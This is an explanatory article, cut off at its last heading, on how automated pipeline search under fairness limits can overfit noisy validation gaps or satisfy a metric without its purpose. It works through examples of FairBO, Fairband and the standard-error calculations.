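# Does automated pipeline search overfit to fairness and compliance metrics?

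## Automated pipeline search and the checks placed inside it

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds a predictive model by training many candidates and returning the one with the best score. A bank might use it to predict which applicants will repay a loan, or an employer might use it to sort job applications. These decisions can affect women and men, or young and old people, unequally, so researchers and software vendors have added fairness checks to the score. A candidate then has to predict well and also treat groups alike by some numerical measure. But a program that compares hundreds of candidates on one batch of data may return a model that passes the check on that batch and fails it on new people, or one that passes on both but still defeats the check's purpose.

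Automated pipeline search looks for a good *pipeline*, the whole chain of steps from raw data to decision: how to fill in missing values, which columns to keep, which learning algorithm to use and with what settings, and above what predicted score a loan applicant is approved. A *configuration* is one complete set of these choices, which a computer can train and score. Even three ways of filling in missing values, two ways of rescaling, five algorithms with a hundred combinations of settings each, and nine possible cut-offs give 27,000 configurations. No search trains them all, so each has a *search budget*, the number of configurations it may train and score. Users often set this budget as a time limit in minutes.

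### One search loop

Before the search starts, someone divides the data into three parts. The learning algorithm fits its model to the training data. The search scores configurations on the validation set. The test set stays out of the search altogether, and its only use is to judge the final choice. The loop then runs like this:

1. The search proposes a configuration, at random to begin with and later with some guidance from the scores so far.
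2. It trains the pipeline on the training data.
3. It scores the trained pipeline on the validation set.
4. If the score beats that of the *incumbent*, the best configuration so far, the new configuration becomes the incumbent.

The search repeats these steps until the budget runs out and then returns the incumbent.

*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) describes a typical automated search. The software keeps a population of 25 pipelines and creates new ones by recombining and mutating the good ones. Simões and Correia set aside a fifth of the dataset to test the final pipeline. Each search runs for 30 minutes on the remaining data, a quarter of which is held back for validation.

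Many tools replace the single validation set with cross-validation: they cut the training data into *k* parts, train *k* times, score each time on the part left out and average the results. IBM's AutoAI ranks its pipelines by such an average, and IBM's *Configuring a classification or regression experiment* allows between three and ten parts, with separate holdout data for measuring performance. The average is steadier than a single score. It is still a validation score, though, because the search chooses by it. Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari (2026), in *HAMLET4Fairness*, write the whole task in one line:

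λ* ∈ argmax over λ ∈ Λ of (1/k) Σᵢ M(λ, trainᵢ, validᵢ)

Here Λ is the set of all configurations, λ is one of them, and M is a quality measure, such as accuracy, that the formula averages over the *k* splits.

Hyperparameter optimisation, AutoML and neural architecture search differ mainly in what Λ contains. Hyperparameter optimisation takes the learning algorithm as given and varies the settings that training does not fit, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. AutoML systems usually choose the algorithm and the preprocessing steps as well. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a hierarchy of settings, so that tree depth, for example, applies only in configurations that use trees. Neural architecture search varies the structure of a neural network, such as which operations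 it contains and how they connect. All three use the same loop and depend on the validation score in the same way.

### Four fairness measures from one table

Suppose a pipeline decides on 200 loan applications in a validation set, half from group A and half from group B. The table assumes the lender knows whether each applicant would have repaid, including those it refused, though real lenders seldom know this.

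| | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 people) | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| Group B (100 people) | 40 | 30 | 60 | 12 | 42 |

The pipeline decides 154 of the 200 cases correctly, an accuracy of 77 per cent. Four common fairness measures follow from the same counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
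|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 60/100 − 42/100 | 0.18 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 48/60 − 30/40 | 0.05 |
| Equalised-odds gap | the larger of 48/60 − 30/40 and 12/40 − 12/60 | 0.10 |
| Four-fifths ratio | 42/100 ÷ 60/100 | 0.70 |

The selection-rate gap compares the share of each group that gets the favourable decision, regardless of who would repay. Papers also call it demographic disparity or difference in statistical parity, and call a gap of zero demographic parity. The equal-opportunity gap compares approval rates only among people who would repay, which are the groups' true-positive rates. The equalised-odds gap also considers the false-positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of an open-source library for such measurements, defines the equalised-odds gap as the larger of the differences in these two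 rates. The four-fifths ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one and must be at least 0.80 to pass, so this pipeline fails. The threshold comes from US employment practice and is used here only as arithmetic. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, stress that it has never been the legal definition of discrimination.

The measures can conflict. A perfect predictor would approve only the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. Its equalised-odds gap would be zero, but its four-fifths ratio would be 0.67, worse than the flawed pipeline's ratio in the table. Fairlearn's page describes equalised odds as a stricter requirement that includes equal selection rates. This is wrong whenever the groups repay at different rates.

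The same model can also pass a fairness test based on differences and fail one based on ratios. In *Mitigating salary bias due to gender using Automl fairness*, an ArcGIS tutorial from the mapping-software company Esri, a model that predicts high salaries selects 28 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women. The difference of 0.20 is within the software's maximum of 0.25, but the ratio of 0.29 is far below its minimum of 0.80.

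### Putting the check into the loop

A *fairness limit*, written ε, is the largest acceptable gap. It is one kind of *compliance check*, a measurable test that stands in for a legal or policy duty. Designers can report the gap next to each pipeline without changing the ranking, or they can make the limit a constraint, so that the search looks for the highest accuracy among configurations with a gap of at most ε. They can also combine accuracy and fairness into one score, or treat them as separate objectives and return every configuration that no other beats on both, a set known as the Pareto front. Weerts and colleagues favour the Pareto front for exploration because it shows how much a tighter limit would reduce accuracy, whereas a constraint yields only one answer.

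IBM's AutoAI can report a fairness metric for each pipeline or use it in the search. According to IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments*, the software can compute a disparate-impact ratio for every pipeline on its leaderboard. This ratio is the favourable-outcome rate of a monitored group divided by that of a reference group. If the model approves 80 per cent of men's insurance claims and 60 per cent of women's, the ratio is 0.75, below the default threshold of 0.80, and the software marks the pipeline as biased. If a user selects "Accuracy and disparate impact", the search also uses the ratio to score pipelines. The scorer returns plain accuracy when the ratio lies between 0.9 and 1.11 and a lower number otherwise. It comes from an open-source library, Lale, whose documentation describes a different formula, a weighted average of accuracy and the ratio with equal weights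 by default. The difference matters because an average lets a good ratio offset poor accuracy at any level.

*Fair Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for an older release of Amazon's open-source library AutoGluon, tunes a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on a German credit dataset under a fairness constraint. It allows 15 trials and a selection-rate gap of at most 0.01 between foreign and other workers. The code that tracks the best configuration so far assigns an error of 1.0, the worst possible, to any configuration over the limit, so high accuracy cannot make up for breaking it. Constrained Bayesian optimisation proposes the configurations, using past scores to predict which ones are likely to be accurate and within the limit.

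The tutorial also makes two mistakes in its checks. Its code splits the data into a training set and a "test" set, then scores all 15 configurations on the "test" set. That set therefore serves as a validation set, and no untouched data remain for evaluating the winner. The code also computes the gap by pairing predictions for the shuffled "test" rows with group labels from the full dataset in its original order. The labels therefore do not match the applicants, and the search narrows a gap between two more or less arbitrary groups.

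Esri's tutorial gives the fullest log. Its software trains ordinary models first, then retrains them with heavier weights on some training examples, increasing those weights each round. *Fairness in Automated Machine Learning* (Płońska and Płoński, 2023) describes the same method in the open-source package MLJAR. In Esri's example, the minimum selection-rate ratio is 0.80, and four of the 15 leaderboard entries pass. The software returns the passing model with the smallest prediction error, which also has the lowest ratio of the four, 0.84; the others reach 0.89 and 0.92. Where accuracy and fairness conflict, a constraint like this tends to select a model just inside the limit, where a small measurement error can determine whether it really passes.

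With an equalised-odds ratio in place of the selection-rate ratio, no model reaches the 0.80 threshold, and the best gets 0.72. The software then prints suggestions, including changing the fairness threshold. The tutorial lowers it to 0.70 and runs the search again, which returns the same model with the same 0.72, now labelled "fair". A person adjusted the threshold to fit the result, and the second run's leaderboard does not show the change. MLJAR's documentation is more careful. It warns that fairness-aware training does not guarantee a fair model, and describes the output as support for human review.

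### Statistical overfitting and metric gaming

Suppose the same lender sets a fairness limit of 0.05 on the selection-rate gap and searches 500 configurations. The validation set has 100 applicants from each group, and the search returns a pipeline that approves 52 from group A and 49 from group B, so it passes with a gap of 0.03. Over the following year, with applicants from the same population, it approves 52 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a gap of 0.12. The validation applicants from group B happened to include nine more people of the sort this pipeline approves than a typical hundred would. With 500 configurations, there was a good chance that some would benefit from an accident like that. This is *statistical overfitting*: a score looks good on the validation set but is worse on new data from the same population. A large enough test set exposes this. Weerts and colleagues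 also warn that candidates chosen on noisy validation scores may break their constraints on the test set or in use.

*Metric gaming* occurs when a score stays good on new data but the goal behind it is not met. The pipeline in the table approved 60 people in group A and 42 in group B. Another configuration could close the gap by approving 18 more people from group B, all of whom will default. Both selection rates would then be 60 per cent, with a gap of zero and a perfect four-fifths ratio of 1.0. These results would hold up on a test set of any size, because the pipeline does approve the groups at equal rates. But no additional creditworthy applicant would have received a loan, 18 people would have debts they cannot pay, and the equalised-odds gap would have doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. The lender would need a different measure, since more data would not help. Fairlearn's documentation quotes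 a textbook version of this case, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other, and so gives the second group a bad track record.

Weerts and colleagues think extreme cases like this one are unlikely to survive on a Pareto front, and they worry more about subtle ones. The numbers here partly support this. The careless pipeline is 68 per cent accurate. A careful pipeline that approved the ten remaining creditworthy applicants in group B before anyone else would also reach equal rates, but with 78 per cent accuracy, so it would beat the careless one. If the data contain too little information about group B for any configuration to identify those ten, however, the careless pipeline competes with the original. It then wins under Lale's equal-weight average, scoring 0.84 to the original's 0.735.

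Simões and Correia scored pipelines partly on the true-positive rate to guard against another degenerate answer, a model that refuses everyone and so has no gap on any of the fairness measures. Accuracy alone would not have ruled out such a model. In the bank marketing dataset, one of the three they used, 88.3 per cent of cases are negative, so always predicting "no" gives that same accuracy. With fairness in the score, the average true-positive rate on that dataset still fell from 0.48 to 0.39, while the selection-rate gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.29. A drift towards refusal would produce that pattern, but so would an ordinary loss of accuracy.

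Both failures can happen even if the optimiser has no intentions. Step 4 of the loop compares two numbers and keeps the configuration with the better one, whether that number is better because of a lucky sample or 18 bad loans.

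## How constrained Bayesian optimisation enforces a fairness limit

A search that proposes configurations at random may mostly train pipelines that predict badly or break the fairness limit. Constrained Bayesian optimisation avoids much of this waste by predicting each untried configuration's error and gap between groups, then training the most promising one next. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) developed a general form of the method in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*. Their running example is minimising the calories in a cookie recipe while ensuring that at least 95 per cent of tasters like the result. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fairness in *Fair Bayesian Optimization* and called their method FairBO. The AutoGluon tutorial described above is based on this research.

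### Predicting the error and the gap

The predictions come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for the score of every possible configuration. The standard deviation is small near configurations the search has already scored and large in unexplored regions. Such a model is called a *surrogate* because it estimates a pipeline's score without training the pipeline, which is slow.

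FairBO fits one Gaussian process to the validation error f(λ) of each configuration λ and another to its gap c(λ). A simpler design would fit only the one for errors, and record the worst possible error for any configuration over the limit. Gelbart and colleagues tried this on a model that sorts documents by topic, and it did much worse than modelling the constraint separately. Their explanation is that a Gaussian process models the sudden jump in error at the limit poorly.

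Now let f* be the error of the best configuration so far that meets the limit. A new configuration improves on it by f* − f(λ), or by nothing if its error is higher. Averaging this improvement over the surrogate's normal distribution gives the *expected improvement*:

EI(λ) = σ_f(λ) · [z Φ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (f* − μ_f(λ)) / σ_f(λ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ its density. EI is high where the predicted error is low, and also where the prediction is very uncertain, so the search both refines good configurations and explores new regions. (Perrone and colleagues print this formula with the variance in place of the standard deviation and with the sign of z reversed. The version here follows Gelbart and colleagues.)

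The second surrogate gives the probability that a configuration meets the limit ε:

P(c(λ) ≤ ε) = Φ((ε − μ_c(λ)) / σ_c(λ))

FairBO multiplies the two, and trains the configuration with the highest product, the *constrained expected improvement*:

cEI(λ) = EI(λ) · P(c(λ) ≤ ε)

Suppose the lender's limit is 0.05 and the best passing configuration has an error of 0.230. The surrogates make these predictions for two untried configurations, X and Y:

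| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error, mean and standard deviation | 0.210, 0.010 | 0.225, 0.010 |
| Predicted gap, mean and standard deviation | 0.070, 0.020 | 0.030, 0.020 |
| z | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 0.0201 | 0.0070 |
| Probability that the gap is at most 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 0.0032 | 0.0059 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would train X because its expected improvement is almost three times Y's. FairBO trains Y because X will probably break the limit. It then measures Y's error and gap, updates both surrogates and starts again. At the start of a search, there may be no passing configuration yet, and so no f*. FairBO then chooses configurations only by their probability of passing, until it finds one that passes.

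The formula relies on two rough assumptions. Multiplying the two terms treats error and gap as independent, although lower error often comes with a larger gap. A normal distribution also gives some probability to negative gaps, which are impossible when the gap is an absolute difference. This hardly matters at a limit of 0.05. At the AutoGluon tutorial's limit of 0.01, however, a configuration with a predicted gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would have a 31 per cent chance of passing, and about half of that would come from negative values. Gelbart and colleagues had the same problem with running times, which also cannot be negative, and modelled their logarithm.

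Perrone and colleagues offer two options for enforcing several fairness limits at once. One multiplies the probabilities of meeting each limit, again assuming independence. The other records only whether a configuration met all the limits, so the surrogate receives the same value for a gap of 0.051 as for a gap of 0.5.

### What the FairBO experiments measured

Perrone and colleagues ran FairBO on three datasets common in fairness research. Adult has about 45,000 US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has records of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks. COMPAS covers about 6,000 defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained on 70 per cent of each dataset, validated on the other 30 per cent, and repeated each experiment ten times. They mainly limited the selection-rate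 gap to 0.05 or 0.1.

On Adult, FairBO found a good model within the limit about five times as fast as random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sometimes got stuck among accurate models with large fairness gaps. When Perrone and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.15, FairBO's advantage shrank, as expected when more configurations meet it.

Changing only an algorithm's settings can shift the gap substantially. In one COMPAS example, a random forest's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67 while its gap fell from 0.13 to 0.04. The most influential settings were usually those for regularisation, a penalty on complexity that makes a model depend less on its data. In a linear model, a stronger penalty shrinks the weight on group membership. It also shrinks the useful weights, and at the extreme the model gives everyone the same answer and has no gap.

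When tuning a linear model, FairBO also did well against methods designed for fair prediction. The table gives each method's average validation error for its best model within a fairness limit of 0.1, after 100 rounds of tuning.

| Method | How it reduces the gap | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | constraint during training | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Zafar | constraint during training | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
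| Adversarial debiasing | second model that tries to guess the group | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |
| FERM preprocessing | altered data | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| SMOTE | rebalanced data, group column removed | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| FairBO | choice of settings only | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |

Only FERM had lower errors, and it did so on all three datasets. FairBO's lead over SMOTE on Adult is smaller than the spread between runs.

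As in the AutoGluon tutorial, all the reported errors and gaps were measured on the data that guided the search, not on a separate test set. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, that this can make the estimates too optimistic.

The omission matters more for fairness than for speed. The experiments show that FairBO quickly finds models with low validation error under a constraint. But every model in the table has a gap of at most 0.1 because the search discarded the rest, and the table would look the same even if half of those models broke the limit on new people. Perrone and colleagues write in their abstract that tuned models "generalize well and are fair", a claim their experiments do not test. They also observe that methods that train with a constraint or an adversary tended to end up well inside the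 limit. Some of FairBO's advantage over Zafar and adversarial debiasing may therefore come from using up the safety margin that those methods left.

### The final choice drops the uncertainty

FairBO treats the fairness gap as uncertain while it searches. When the budget runs out, it returns the most accurate configuration whose *observed* gap met the limit, without using the probability of passing.

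Suppose configuration Y, once trained, has an error of 0.222 and a measured gap of 0.047. The measured gap meets the limit, and Y replaces the incumbent, whose error was 0.230. The surrogate had predicted a gap of 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.020. If the measured gap has sampling noise of the same size, which is about right for a validation set with 1,000 applicants per group, the updated prediction is halfway between the predicted and measured gaps, at 0.0385, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The probability that Y's true gap meets the limit is then 79 per cent, but FairBO would return Y anyway.

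Gelbart and colleagues require a solution to meet each constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05 in some of their experiments. Y would fail this stricter test. If the old incumbent had a predicted gap of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.015, it would have a 98 per cent probability of meeting the fairness limit. The stricter rule would therefore return the old incumbent instead of Y, lowering accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

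Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, treat this last decision as a separate problem, because noisy constraints can make it unclear which of the configurations already tried are acceptable. Besides the 1 − δ rule, they consider multiplying each configuration's improvement over some poor baseline by its probability of passing. With a baseline error of 0.30, this also favours the old incumbent, by 0.068 to 0.062. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) points out that sometimes no configuration reaches the required probability, for example because there are too few data about the constraint. That would be useful for a lender to know, but FairBO's rule would hide it whenever some configuration happened to score under the limit.

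The stricter rule would still not fully protect a pipeline search. Letham and colleagues were tuning systems at Facebook with randomised experiments on users, so each configuration had its own measurement error. A pipeline search usually scores every configuration on the same validation applicants. If those applicants make one pipeline's gap look small, they probably do the same for similar pipelines. A standard Gaussian process would treat that agreement as evidence that the small gap is real, so the 95 per cent figure would be too high.

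### Searching for a curve of trade-offs

A constraint requires someone to choose the fairness limit ε before the search. Multi-objective search instead looks for the whole Pareto front, and a person picks one configuration from it afterwards.

A recent example, *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), starts with 50 random forests, each with its own settings and its own percentage of training records in which the search flips the sensitive attribute. An evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, compares them in pairs on accuracy and the selection-rate gap, and ranks them by the results. It recombines and mutates the best forests and repeats the process for 25 generations. It then returns every forest that no other dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

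Researchers disagree about whether a constraint or the whole front of trade-offs suits fairness better. Perrone and colleagues prefer a constraint where a law or regulation sets an acceptable range, because mapping the whole front wastes time on models nobody could use. Some of the same researchers also worked on mapping the front, in Schmucker, Donini and colleagues' *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, favour the front for the same reason as Weerts and colleagues, and add that the single trade-off a constraint aims at may be unattainable. A constraint seems right for a lender with a fixed limit, who needs one good model within it, and the front for a lender still deciding on a limit. Anyone choosing from the front still selects on validation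 scores, and Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, note that models on the validation front may not be on the front for test data.

### Fairband's 111 per cent

Cruz and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed Fairband, a search that needs less computation. It is based on Hyperband, which trains many configurations on a little data and drops most of them early. One round starts 81 configurations on 1.2 per cent of the training data. The best 27 then train on 3.7 per cent, the best nine on 11 per cent, the best three on 33 per cent, and the best one on all of it. Other rounds start fewer configurations with more data each. The method assumes that configurations that balance accuracy and fairness well on little data will also do so on a lot.

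Fairband ranks the configurations by a weighted average of predictive performance ρ and fairness φ:

g(λ) = α · ρ(λ) + (1 − α) · φ(λ)

In the automatic version, FB-auto, the weight on performance changes during the search: α = 0.5 · (average φ − average ρ) + 0.5, where φ is fairness and ρ is performance. If the models so far average 0.6 on performance and 0.3 on fairness, α becomes 0.35 and fairness gets the remaining weight of 0.65. FB-auto sets no fairness limit ε, so it can still select an accurate model with poor fairness.

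The best-known result is a 111 per cent average gain in fairness for a 6 per cent loss of performance, on a private dataset of more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, about one in a hundred of them fraudulent. Performance was the share of frauds caught while wrongly flagging under 5 per cent of honest applicants. Fairness was the lowest false-positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so 100 per cent means equal rates. Over 15 runs, FB-auto averaged 74.2 per cent on fairness and caught 64.0 per cent of the frauds, while ordinary Hyperband averaged 35.2 per cent on fairness and caught 68.4 per cent of the frauds.

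These scores come from test data the search had not used, so they are better evidence than anything in the FairBO paper. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the fairer models would approve 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants. However, the result rests on one bank dataset, one measure of fairness and a baseline that did not take age into account. The team's earlier paper, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), reported an even better trade-off on the Adult dataset, with 44.8 per cent more fairness for 0.8 per cent less accuracy. That figure compares two models picked from a plot of thousands, and illustrates what exists in the search space.

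Cruz and colleagues also published validation and test scores for three public datasets: Adult, COMPAS and Donors Choose, which concerns funding for school projects. They again measured fairness as a ratio between groups, using true-positive rates for Adult and Donors Choose and false-positive rates for COMPAS.

| Fairness score, per cent | FB-auto, validation | FB-auto, test | Hyperband, validation | Hyperband, test |
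|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | 68.1 | 74.2 | 32.3 | 35.2 |
| Donors Choose | 98.2 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 35.0 |
| Adult | 94.7 | 90.9 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| COMPAS | 95.8 | 90.0 | 45.4 | 51.2 |

On the bank data, fairness was higher on the test set than on the validation set for every method tested. On the public datasets, fairness fell from validation to test in all 12 results from the four fairness-aware searches, but rose in eight of the nine results from the three ordinary searches. If the people in the test sets had simply been harder to treat equally, fairness should have fallen for the ordinary searches too. The most likely explanation is that the fairness-aware searches selected models for their validation fairness, and the drop is what statistical overfitting would look like. Performance followed a similar pattern on Donors Choose, where Hyperband, which selects for performance alone,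 lost 7.3 points of precision and FB-auto lost 3.5.

Most of the benefit carried over to the test data, where FB-auto's models were still far fairer than Hyperband's on Donors Choose. A pass or fail verdict is more likely to change between validation and test. With a minimum ratio of 80 per cent, the fairness-aware version of random search would have passed comfortably on Donors Choose, with an average validation score of 97.0, and then narrowly failed with 79.5 on the test set. The fairness-aware version of TPE, another Bayesian method, would also have passed on validation and failed on test, both on Donors Choose and on COMPAS. Its score on COMPAS dropped from 81.8 to 69.5.

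Dataset size probably explains part of the pattern. The bank dataset is roughly ten times as large as Adult or Donors Choose and a hundred times as large as COMPAS. Size cannot explain all of it, because FB-auto lost 11.7 points on Donors Choose and only 3.8 on Adult.

### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly moved towards combined scores and trade-off curves, and test sets have become more common. Simões and Correia search over whole pipelines using a weighted sum, with 80 per cent of the weight on performance and 20 per cent on the average of three fairness measures. On test data, they report 14.5 per cent better fairness for 9.4 per cent lower performance. The fairness figure is not comparable with Fairband's 111 per cent, because it averages relative changes in three kinds of gap, while Fairband's is the growth of one ratio. The average also hides large differences. The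 selection-rate gap shrank by 30 per cent on a credit-card dataset but by only 4 per cent on Adult, where the equalised-odds gap went from 0.99 to 0.97 (1 is the worst possible value). Simões and Correia compare every combination of age, race and sex and take the widest difference, so a few people in a tiny subgroup may be enough to keep the equalised-odds gap high.

For *FairRF*, d'Aloisio and colleagues used 50 per cent of their data for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Compared with standard classifiers, FairRF had the smallest selection-rate gap in seven of eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. However, they say in one place that the search scored candidates on the validation set and in another that it used the testing set. If it used the testing set, the results have the same weakness as FairBO's. When comparing FairRF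 with methods that return one model, they also average over all the forests on the front, so the results do not show how a single forest chosen by a user would perform.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) has a cleaner design. The search objective is prediction error plus α times the difference between the distributions of men's and women's predicted scores. The researchers run a separate search for each of several values of α and find the Pareto front among the winning models. They exclude models with too much error, choose one of the rest, retrain it and evaluate it once on the test set.

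*FairAgent* (2025), a system in which language-model agents build the pipeline, still uses a fixed limit. It tunes the settings to meet the user's fairness constraint "as precisely as possible" while maximising accuracy.

Other research adds a check after the search. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses validation data only to choose candidates, then uses a separate calibration set to determine which of them are acceptable. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also covers keeping one risk under a limit while minimising another. To apply this check, the lender would set aside some applicants' data until the search had finished, then reject Y if its gap on those applicants did not give enough evidence that it met the limit.

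## Why the best of many noisy fairness scores misleads

The lender's search in the opening example returned a pipeline with a measured gap of 0.03 and a true gap of 0.12. How likely an error this large is depends on how precisely a validation set can measure the gap and how many configurations the search evaluated.

### The standard error of a gap

A pipeline either approves an applicant or does not. If it approves a share p of a group in the long run, each decision has variance p(1 − p), and the approval rate among n randomly drawn applicants has variance p(1 − p)/n. The selection-rate gap is the difference between two such rates, measured on different people, so the variances add. The square root of their sum is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one:

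SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

The lender had 100 applicants per group and true approval rates of 52 and 40 per cent, so the measured gap had a standard error of 0.07. The measured gap was 0.09 too low. An error at least that large in that direction happens about one time in ten, so it is not unusual among 500 configurations.

Each variance has its own group's size in the denominator, so the smaller group usually dominates the sum. For example, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports 690 men and 310 women in the German Credit dataset. Holding out 30 per cent for validation, as the FairBO experiments did, leaves 300 rows, with about 207 men and 93 women. Suppose a pipeline's true approval rates are 75 per cent for men and 65 per cent for women. The men add 0.1875/207 = 0.0009 to the variance and the women 0.2275/93 = 0.0024, so the standard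 error is 0.058. The women account for 73 per cent of the variance despite being 31 per cent of the rows. Adding 93 women would cut the standard error to 0.046, while adding 1,863 men would cut it only to 0.050. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) reaches the same conclusion using a confidence interval that widens as the smaller group's share of the data falls. Weerts and colleagues suggest oversampling groups that random sampling would leave too small.

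Accuracy is easier to measure because it is a single average over all 300 people. At 75 per cent accuracy, its standard error is √(0.1875/300) = 0.025, less than half that of the gap. Even with 150 men and 150 women, and equal variances, the gap's standard error would be twice that of the overall average, because each rate would use half the data and the two errors would combine. A search can therefore identify which pipelines predict well more reliably than which pipelines treat the groups alike.

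Experiments also show that fairness scores are noisy. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that results varied most on fairness measures, and that comparisons by selection rate were steadier than comparisons by equalised odds, which use only part of the data for each rate. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) retrained models on many resampled training sets and found that overall error stayed roughly the same from run to run while subgroup error rates varied widely. On German Credit, the researchers still considered the variance of their estimates high after training 1,001,000 random-forest models. Resampling the training set adds a source of noise that the formula above leaves out, because the formula treats the trained pipeline as fixed and accounts only for which people end up in the validation set.

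According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the German Credit data, the applicants' sex also can't be recovered, because single men and non-single women share a code. The count of 310 women comes from a faulty code table. The calculations here use only the dataset's size and proportions.

### Ten chances to pass a limit of 0.05

Take the pipeline with approval rates of 75 and 65 per cent, whose true gap is 0.10, and a fairness limit of 0.05. It passes if the measured difference, men's rate minus women's, falls between −0.05 and 0.05. With a normal distribution around 0.10 and a standard error of 0.058, the probability is

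Φ((0.05 − 0.10)/0.058) − Φ((−0.05 − 0.10)/0.058) ≈ 0.19

So a pipeline with twice the permitted gap passes about 19 per cent of the time. If a search scores ten such pipelines and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88 per cent.

The errors in the ten measured gaps are correlated because the search scores every pipeline on the same 300 applicants. An unusually strong set of 93 women, for example, would shrink all ten gaps. The correlation is higher when pipelines agree on more applicants. For two pipelines with these approval rates, it is about 0.8 if they disagree on 8 per cent of applicants and roughly 0.5 if they disagree on 20 per cent.

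| Correlation between any two pipelines' errors | Probability that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 42% |
| 1 | 19% |

Different settings of a single learning algorithm often produce similar models, so the lower half of the table is probably more realistic for them than the 88 per cent. A search across different algorithms would fall higher in the table. All these figures assume that the ten pipelines were fixed in advance. A search that uses earlier scores to choose later configurations needs a separate analysis, which is in the next section.

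Correlated errors make a search less likely to produce any false passes, but when it does, it tends to produce more of them. The average across all searches is 1.9 out of ten at any correlation. Among searches with at least one false pass, the average is about two if errors are independent and four or five if their correlation is 0.8. A user may take several passing pipelines as confirmation, although all of them passed because of the same unrepresentative sample of women.

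Shared errors largely cancel when someone compares two similar pipelines, so the validation set can rank pipelines better than it can measure any one of them. This doesn't help when checking a pipeline against a fixed limit, because the result depends on the absolute size of its fairness gap.

### The same calculation on Adult

The Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, so a 30 per cent validation set has 14,653 rows. The next table compares the two datasets, using the counts by sex and outcome from *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023). To isolate the effect of size, the comparison uses the same assumed pipeline behaviour for both: 75 per cent accuracy, approval rates of 75 and 65 per cent, a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 50 per cent.

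| Measure | German Credit: smallest group it relies on | Standard error | Adult: smallest group it relies on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 300 people | 0.025 | 14,653 people | 0.004 |
| Selection-rate gap | 93 women | 0.058 | 4,858 women | 0.008 |
| True-positive-rate gap | 60 women with good credit | 0.061 | 531 women with high incomes | 0.019 |
| False-positive-rate gap | 33 women with bad credit | 0.109 | 4,327 women with lower incomes | 0.010 |

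On Adult, a pipeline with a true selection-rate gap of 0.10 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting a limit of 0.05, and the chance that any of ten such pipelines meets it is still negligible. Consistent with this, *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) ran fairness methods on ten random splits of Adult and found little variation in accuracy or fairness. Results on its other datasets were similar.

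A pipeline with a true gap of 0.06, just over the limit, still passes on Adult about one time in ten. Among ten independent pipelines with that gap, at least one passes about two times in three. More data will not eliminate false passes, because a search for maximum accuracy tends to finish close to the limit, but it does make the violations smaller. In this example the lender would exceed its limit by 0.01, whereas with 300 rows it could easily exceed it by 0.05.

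Even Adult is small for some purposes. Its equalised-odds gap depends on 531 high-earning women, and some groups defined by both race and gender have fewer than 50 people in the whole dataset.

### The winner's curse

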